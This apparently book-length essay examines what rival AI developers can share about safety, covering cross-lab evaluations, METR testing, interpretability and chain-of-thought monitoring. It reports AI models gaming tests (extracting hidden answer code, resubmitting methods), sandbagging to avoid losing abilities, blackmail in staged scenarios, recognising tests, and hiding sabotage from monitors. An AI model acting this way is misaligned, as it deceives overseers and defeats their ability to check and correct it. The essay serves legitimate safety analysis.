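### From rival states to rival firms

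Bucknall and colleagues assess cooperation between rival states, with the United States and China as their main example. They rate four areas by asking whether working together in them would advance AI capability worldwide, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Advances capability worldwide | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
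|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a developer used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and research software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

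Like states, firms worry about helping a rival catch up, but they are protecting sales instead of national power. They also worry about exposing sensitive information, though most of their secrets are commercial. A firm has less reason than a state to worry about raising capability worldwide, because a method that improves every developer's model equally doesn't let any of them take customers from the others. Sabotage is probably less of a danger between companies that can sue each other, but a company still has to trust any rival it allows to test an unreleased model.

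The ratings don't account for what a firm could earn by keeping a method to itself. A government might lose nothing by sharing a technique that is worth millions to the company that invented it. Bucknall and colleagues also set aside the benefits of cooperating in each area, so a low risk rating does not mean that cooperation there is worth the effort. The two areas they rate safest, protocols and verification, mostly involve writing down or confirming what developers already know. The ratings are therefore little help with methods such as reward-hacking fixes, which work by changing the model.

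### Sharing a system that does safety research

A developer could also share an AI system that finds safety methods. Chen and colleagues built such a system from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on *alignment*, which means making models behave as people intend. They gave it ten failures to correct, including deception, reward hacking, making up facts, and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then tested the model and posted the result where the other agents could see and build on it. This continued for up to 48 hours. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so a method that raised a model's score from 60% to 90% closed three-quarters of the gap.

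Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. When the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, those models improved too.

For comparison, 28 people with AI safety research experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed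 20%. The human figure is the average of six proposals, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of them.

A developer could share the methods the agents found without giving away much of Claude's ability. The rules prohibited *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's ability. About three-quarters of the methods used answers the small model had written itself, and a rival could do the same with its own model.

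Firms would find it much harder to share the system without also sharing a way to automate research in general. Anthropic has released the software that organises the agents, so that others can use it to align their own models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already released a similar system in *A3* (2026). The basic cycle of proposing, training and testing is not specific to safety. If a rival replaced the deception tests with programming tests, the agents would search for ways to make its model better at programming.

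Anthropic may have given up little by releasing the software, though, because a rival with a capable model could write something similar. The software's design does seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues stopped agents from seeing one another's results on one failure, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although this was a single trial. But the agents also depend on the model that runs them, and Anthropic sells access to that model rather than releasing it.

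Another experiment came closer to automating the development of frontier models. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is less impressive because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Still, a rival that learned how to make a weaker model train a stronger one could also try to use the technique to increase capability.

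If developers shared the system and all relied on the same tests, they could also all miss the same problem, because the agents can correct only failures that a test detects. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

If such systems become reliable, developers will save less by sharing individual fixes, because each could find its own in a few days. They would still need people to choose and check the tests. A good test for a newly discovered failure would then be more useful to a rival than any one fix, because the rival's own agents could use the test to search for a fix.

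## Evaluations as shared measurement

Evaluations that rivals share would work much like the reference lines chipmakers used to check their microscopes. A developer can run a shared evaluation on an unreleased model and keep the score private.

A test question becomes much less informative once a model has trained on the answer, whereas a silicon line stays 100 nm wide however many companies measure it. Scores also depend heavily on how the tester sets up the model and what counts as success.

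### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could break into a company's network. The *method* might be to build imitation networks with known weaknesses and let the model attack them. The *test items* are the individual networks. *Elicitation* is the prompting, extra training and software that bring out the model's best performance. The software includes the *harness*, which gives the model its task, runs the tools it calls and determines how much of its earlier work it can see.

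The *scoring rule* defines a successful break-in and sets the number of attempts. The *results* might be that the model broke into 40 of 100 networks. The *danger threshold* is the result at which the developer would add safeguards or delay the release.

| Part | What a rival learns from seeing it | Likely cost of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How to look for the problem | Small |
| Test items | The exact tasks, which it could train on | The test may stop working |
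| Elicitation | How to get more out of a model | Large for new techniques |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success | Almost none |
| Results | What the model can do and where it fails | Large before release, smaller afterwards |
| Danger threshold | When the developer would hold a model back | Small, though it invites criticism |

These ratings are judgements about typical cases. Scoring rules and thresholds are most like chip standards, because they become more useful when everyone adopts them. Elicitation is closer to a process recipe, since a developer usually knows best how to get good work out of its own model. But developers also publish advice on using the models they sell, because customers who get better results have more reason to keep paying.

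### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) describes the other.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
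|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up facts, scheming |
| Main method | An AI agent held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and a Claude model scored them | Sets of difficult prompts, plus 13 simulated tasks that each model attempted 100 times |

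Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Both worked through a public *API*, the interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model, so neither handed over model weights or an unreleased model. Each relaxed some filters outside its models that would otherwise have blocked the tests.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models on most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. In a fictional scenario that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those of the other models.

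OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more but also made up more answers.

Which model did better on those factual questions depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Both are right on half the questions they answer. The second gives more correct answers, but also 50 false ones, compared with the first model's 15. OpenAI turned off web browsing for these tests and noted that all the models score extremely well with it on.

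The exercise also exposed faults in the tests. OpenAI used a model to grade the jailbreak answers, and when its researchers read them, they found that grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini on the main jailbreak test. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants he despised, and the grading model counted Opus 4's reply as a failure even though it suggested lawful criteria such as income and rental history.

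Both companies also developed many of their tests on their own models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenario around Claude's known faults and built its main harness for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the harness was unfamiliar. OpenAI wrote nearly all its scheming tasks to catch its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

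### What the companies did not exchange

Anthropic could not run tests that depended on a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because its tools did not work well with that model's API. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but each ran its own tests. Testing a rival's model through an API sends the test items to the rival's computers, so each company still had to trust the other not to train on them.

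The exercise seems to have been more useful for improving the tests than for discovering unknown dangers. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, though some tests covered subjects it had not emphasised. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. The team thought releasing tests openly would reach more developers. Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models.

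The companies' rivalry soon disrupted their cooperation. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who took part, still hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice".

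### Was there a second round?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, but there is no public sign that they signed it or ran another round of tests. The news came from The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the talks as continuing in September, whereas Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage.

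*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the proposed deal would have given OpenAI and Anthropic API access to each other's commercial models and required each to promise not to keep the other's data. A Chinese news summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the deal excluded unreleased models and that the companies' lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year. These limits would have protected both companies' secrets, but with unreleased models excluded, a rival could have found a danger only after the public was exposed to it.

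An OpenAI executive said in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That work may not have included testing one another's models.

### Three scores from one set of attempts

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. It gives the model tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

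METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it submitted work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
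|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%, so tasks of this length would be beyond the horizon under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and within it if cheating counted as success.

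The usual rule, counting cheating as failure, suits a customer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had not found a way to cheat. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

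METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" danger threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

Two developers with identical records could report time horizons that differ by a factor of 24 if each chose a rule after seeing the results. They would need to agree on the rule beforehand. They would also need to agree on the task instructions, because METR thinks the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats.

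### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing context (the material a model can draw on as it works), which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

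ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six settings for how much the model reasons, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued in July 2026 that the standard harness was misleading. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI recommended testing models with the settings it uses in its own products.

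ARC Prize replied that a common harness allows comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should solve the games with it. It now reports both kinds of score, clearly labeled. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how comparisons go wrong when people drop the labels. Many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

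The common harness is better for comparing rivals, although it may still suit some companies' models more than others. The developer's own settings are more informative for a danger test, because an attacker would use whatever works best. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Its harness discarded hidden reasoning between turns, and Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to how well each model could work in that harness. Without accounting for this, a tester might have judged OpenAI's models less dangerous than they were.

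### Keeping test items out of training

When developers share test items, the items can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 100-question test, but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100. It gets those 20 right and half of the remaining 80, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. Leaks can also make a model look safer than it is, if it learns to behave well in the test scenarios but not elsewhere.

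Developers usually protect an evaluation by publishing some items for practice and holding back others for the real test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the organisation reports top scores only on its held-out sets. Developers can then share a method and a few examples without revealing the held-back items.

But new test items cost money. People made all 135 ARC-AGI-3 games by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize then tried the games on about 500 members of the public, paying $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game. If each person came once, the session fees alone were about $57,500. That is modest for a large developer, but tests of dangerous skills may need experts, and testers have to replace items that leak. Keeping questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes in them.

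AI agents can generate new scenarios cheaply, as Anthropic's did in 2025. But Bowman and colleagues warned that the absolute scores were meaningless because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Keeping a test secret also does not help if the model can find the answers during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it, unlike a wafer, which has the same defects whether or not anyone inspects it. One of OpenAI's 2025 scenarios led o3 to believe that a high score would cause its developers to remove some of its abilities. o3's chain of thought, the text it wrote while working towards an answer, included a plan to get some questions wrong on purpose.

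METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR will worry that they have learned to avoid detection.

Held-out items do little to stop a model from evading an evaluation, because it can recognise an unfamiliar test by its general style. METR thinks that ruling out this evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, the kind of access a developer has most reason to deny a rival.

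### Danger tests that advertise the product

A test of whether a model can attack computers also measures how well it could help defend them, so a high score is both a warning about the model and an advertisement for it. According to Simon Willison, OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers.

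After a launch, developers can publish evaluation results with little commercial harm. Before a launch, rivals would learn from the same results how much better the next product will be. A rival that ran the tests itself would learn even more, because it could see which tasks the model solved and how. Developers could limit what rivals learn by telling each other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, but a rival would then have no way to check the claim.

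### What neutral testers cost

A neutral tester can see information that rivals should not, much as MITRE holds airlines' safety data. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up the harness and answered questions about the company's safety practices. Anthropic's researchers had received much less in 2025.

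In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions and that companies may reasonably check for trade secrets. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic later agreed to let six METR employees see almost everything its own risk team sees, but withheld user data, legal information and details of its models' design. Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish,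 but it can ask for deletions in categories agreed in advance. The method and results are therefore shared while the model's design stays private, much as Sematech tested machines without needing its members' recipes.

Testers can avoid these restrictions by relying less on developers. Gray Swan, a start-up, says it funds its own public assessments and controls the conclusions. It put many companies' models through 25 scenarios that tempted them to cheat, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are easier to compare than those from the 2025 exercise because one tester used the same scenarios for every model. But testers can't tell from the scenarios alone whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

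Government institutes can test models before release, and they don't sell competing products. According to NIST, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and gave OpenAI their findings before the launch. The institutes need political permission as well as the developer's. Aliyeva's *US shared secret AI tech with Britain* reports that in late September 2026 the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving their newest models to the British institute, then reversed the decision.

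## Interpretability and access to a model's reasoning

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations, which may let them tell whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. Developers can share methods and software for this work, or findings about how language models work in general. They can also give others access to a particular model's weights, chain of thought, or *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing a text).

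| What a developer shares | What a rival gains | Nearest equivalent in chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and software | A way to study its own models | A measurement method |
| General findings | Knowledge that may apply to its own models | Basic process science |
| Chain of thought | Worked examples it could train on | Part of a process recipe |
| Activations | Details of how the model represents what it has learned | Most of a process recipe |
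| Weights | The model itself | The recipe and the finished product |

A general interpretability finding seems similar to the discovery by Japan's crystal researchers that carbon and oxygen in silicon caused defects. Every chipmaker could use that discovery without revealing its own recipe. Access to a model's reasoning seems more like the process data that AT&T withheld from Sematech's other members.

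### What circuit tracing needs and produces

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method developed at Anthropic for diagramming the steps a model took to choose its next word.

A researcher who can record a model's activations trains a second network, called a *transcoder*, to imitate the parts of the model that do much of its processing at each word. The transcoder can have millions of *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. Only around a hundred are active at any one word, which makes them easier to study than the model's own units.

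She then gives the model a prompt, such as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin", so it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A "Dallas" feature with an activity of 2 and a direct connection of 0.2 to the same "Austin" feature contributes 0.4. Nearly four-fifths of the total of 1.9 comes through the Texas feature, so the model seems to have identified the state before naming its capital.

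The full diagram can have millions of connections, so the researcher removes the minor ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other elements to a tenth, but the diagram then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Finally, she changes a feature's activity in the original model and checks whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

The diagrams leave out a good deal. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, which imitates those parts, the model's first choice for the next word stayed the same only about half the time. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the diagram did not show how it had picked the right option.

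A diagram can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder sometimes replaced a multi-step calculation with one-step shortcuts that gave the same answer. In the Dallas example, an error like this would make the model appear to jump straight from Dallas to Austin when it had gone through Texas first.

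Ameisen and colleagues published their equations, advice on training transcoders and code for exploring the diagrams. A rival can use all of this on its own model without learning anything more about Claude. The transcoder they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku is more sensitive because it imitates part of a commercial model. Its features, which number up to 30 million, would show a rival what the model had learned to recognise.

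### Common tools and small open models

In May 2025 Anthropic released a library for circuit tracing on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Participants in its fellowship programme led the project with the research group Decode, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). By August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, EleutherAI and Goodfire had written a joint account of trying to reproduce and extend the method. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications confirmed many of the original findings. For example, Google's small Gemma 2 model reached the answer "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas", although it also used direct shortcuts.

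The library first covered small models from Google and Meta, and later one from the Chinese company Alibaba. EleutherAI wrote a separate library. Users had made more than 7,000 diagrams on the public website Neuronpedia by the time of the joint account. In 2026 the library added support for transcoders trained by Meta researchers, according to Neuronpedia.

The companies could work together so easily because none had to open its best model to the others. They used the small models to test their tools, much as chipmakers used NIST's reference lines to check an instrument before measuring something secret. But researchers learned less from the small models. Lindsey and colleagues found that these models' behaviour was often less interesting than Claude 3.5 Haiku's, and were still working on extending the tools to larger models.

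### Reading words a model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced a less compute-intensive method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens estimates how a small change in the model's activations would affect the chance of the model producing that word, immediately or later. Averaging these estimates over 1,000 texts gives a pattern of activity for each word. Researchers can then look for these patterns while the model runs and list words it is ready to use but may never write.

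Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the researchers detected it partway through the model's processing using a tool called the J-lens. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". Suppressing all the most active patterns left the model fluent but reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning to almost nothing.

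The findings most relevant to safety come from a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens found "fake" and "fictional" in its activations. Without intervention, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to being in a test. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment through the customer interface, because it involves reading and changing the model's activations.

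Anthropic released its code, and before publication it sent a draft to Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. His review appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and he was satisfied that they had reproduced the core claims. Some experiments worked only weakly, and those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thought the failures might be due to his team's mistakes or to a less capable model.

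A finding about one model may need retesting on another, more than a finding about silicon does when it is applied in a different factory. The J-lens method, however, is very easy to reproduce. Nanda reports that an AI coding agent, given the paper, implemented it fairly well. A rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips. On the appropriability test, then, Anthropic could have kept the J-lens to itself only by not publishing the idea.

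Nanda wants to use the J-lens to audit Google's Gemini models. He expects it to suggest explanations for odd behaviour but not to confirm them reliably. Google can run these audits without showing Gemini to Anthropic, and Anthropic loses few customers if Google understands Gemini better, unless that understanding also helps Google make Gemini more capable.

### Does published interpretability speed up capability research?

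Interpretability researchers hope to improve models. Lindsey and colleagues write that they want to "debug" known faults by changing training data or algorithms. A developer could presumably fix a weakness in mathematics this way, as well as a tendency to deceive.

Published interpretability research has helped people design a model in at least one documented case. Anthropic researchers had described *induction heads*, parts of a model that continue a pattern by finding an earlier example of it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", induction heads help the model predict "Sally". In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used this pattern-completion task and a similar one to learn why an alternative to the Transformer (the design behind nearly all frontier models) was worse at language. They then designed a new component that handled both tasks.

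The J-lens paper provides a second case. If a model reasons with patterns for words it might later say, then changing what it would say might change how it reasons. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its rate of dishonest behaviour fell, even though they never trained it on the task itself. They call this a general-purpose technique, so in principle a developer could try it for other aims, but the improvement they report is in the model's conduct.

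People usually reply that such effects have been small, and so far that seems right. The component in the first case brought the alternative design close to the Transformer's performance but not past it. Its designers might also have found a suitable task without Anthropic's work, since the other task they used tests much the same kind of recall. But nobody seems to have measured how much time published interpretability research has saved capability researchers, and a developer that used a rival's findings to improve its training would have little reason to say so.

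The reply will also become less convincing if interpretability succeeds. Today's methods explain small parts of a model's behaviour, often after a lot of work, which limits their value for safety and capability. A method that could reliably find the cause of any failure would be valuable for both. A developer that shares everything now might reasonably stop when its methods become that good.

### Why developers hide the chain of thought

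Reading a chain of thought takes far less skill than tracing circuits. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the text can be informative. A Transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach the early ones only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing.

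"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" has authors from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who wrote as individuals. The paper asks developers to agree on standard tests of *monitorability*, roughly how well someone reading the chain of thought could detect misbehaviour. It also asks them to publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

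Researchers have warned that reasoning text is often incomplete, so outsiders have good reason to test it. They can alter a step and see whether the model's answer changes. If reversing a crucial step leaves the answer the same, the text probably did not guide the answer. Outsiders who see only a summary of the reasoning can't run this test.

OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and offered them a summary instead. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons.

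The monitoring argument is less self-serving than it may sound. If users could read everything a model wrote while reasoning, some of it would embarrass the company, which would then be tempted to train the model to write something more presentable. OpenAI later found that models trained strongly in this way can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues also thought showing users the text could backfire, but made no recommendation either way.

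But this is mainly an argument against showing the text to the public. Sharing it with a few researchers bound by a confidentiality agreement would create much less pressure to tidy it up, and METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under such an agreement. Competitive advantage is a reason to hide the text from rivals, including their safety researchers.

The commercial worry about sharing chains of thought is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on them. A chain of thought gives the rival's model the reasoning steps to copy as well as the answer. Distillation may not take much text. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) trained an open-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning text from Google's Gemini, and its score on a difficult mathematics competition roughly doubled. A frontier developer with a strong reasoning model of its own would probably gain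 less. Still, a study of whether reasoning is trustworthy could easily need more than 1,000 examples, so limiting how many a rival receives would not give much protection.

Developers can avoid some of the problem by sharing ways to measure a model's reasoning text instead of the text itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that lets any capable language model score the text's *legibility* (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and *coverage* (whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer). OpenAI released its own set of tests in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. A developer can run such tests in-house and publish only the scores, but outsiders then have to trust them.

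Developers could also run an outside researcher's experiments themselves and return the results, much as imec's staff process wafers for an equipment maker. This arrangement would suit a test that alters one step in a model's reasoning and counts how often the answer changes. It would work badly for exploratory research, where people often don't know what they are looking for until they have read many examples.

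### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI published the study *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot control what it writes while reasoning will find it hard to hide a plan there. Later that year, in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's system card, a longer safety document, described the drop in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

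When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought the danger might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It stressed that most of the evidence came from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring.

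OpenAI considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This evidence is somewhat weaker if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

If chains of thought become less informative, outsiders will learn less about safety when firms share them, but rivals may still be able to train on them. Methods that examine activations would then matter more. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about its own auditing. Nanda does not expect chain-of-thought monitoring to work forever and regards tools like the J-lens as a backup, though he is unsure how well they would work on a model that does most of its reasoning without words.

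Astra may be a step in that direction. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses a *looped* Transformer, which can pass its internal results through the same layers several times before writing the next word. More of the reasoning can then happen without being written out. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

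Such a standard would be a bigger commitment for developers than sharing research. A company gives up very little by publishing a test of monitorability. But if hidden reasoning makes models more capable or cheaper to run, a developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable could lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both use the same test.

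## Who sets and polices the line between AI developers

An industry-wide standard for readable reasoning, like any other agreement about what AI developers share, would need someone to write it and someone to check that developers follow it. American chipmakers had Sematech for this, which had its own budget and factory, and engineers on loan. By December 2026, AI developers had one working agreement to exchange information, a plan for a standards body, and two sets of public promises. Only the information exchange agreement was designed mainly to pass knowledge between developers.

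### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit launched in July 2023. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws*, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
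- *Threats*, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A member might pass on what it knows about an attacker and the attacker's methods.
- *Capabilities of concern*, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

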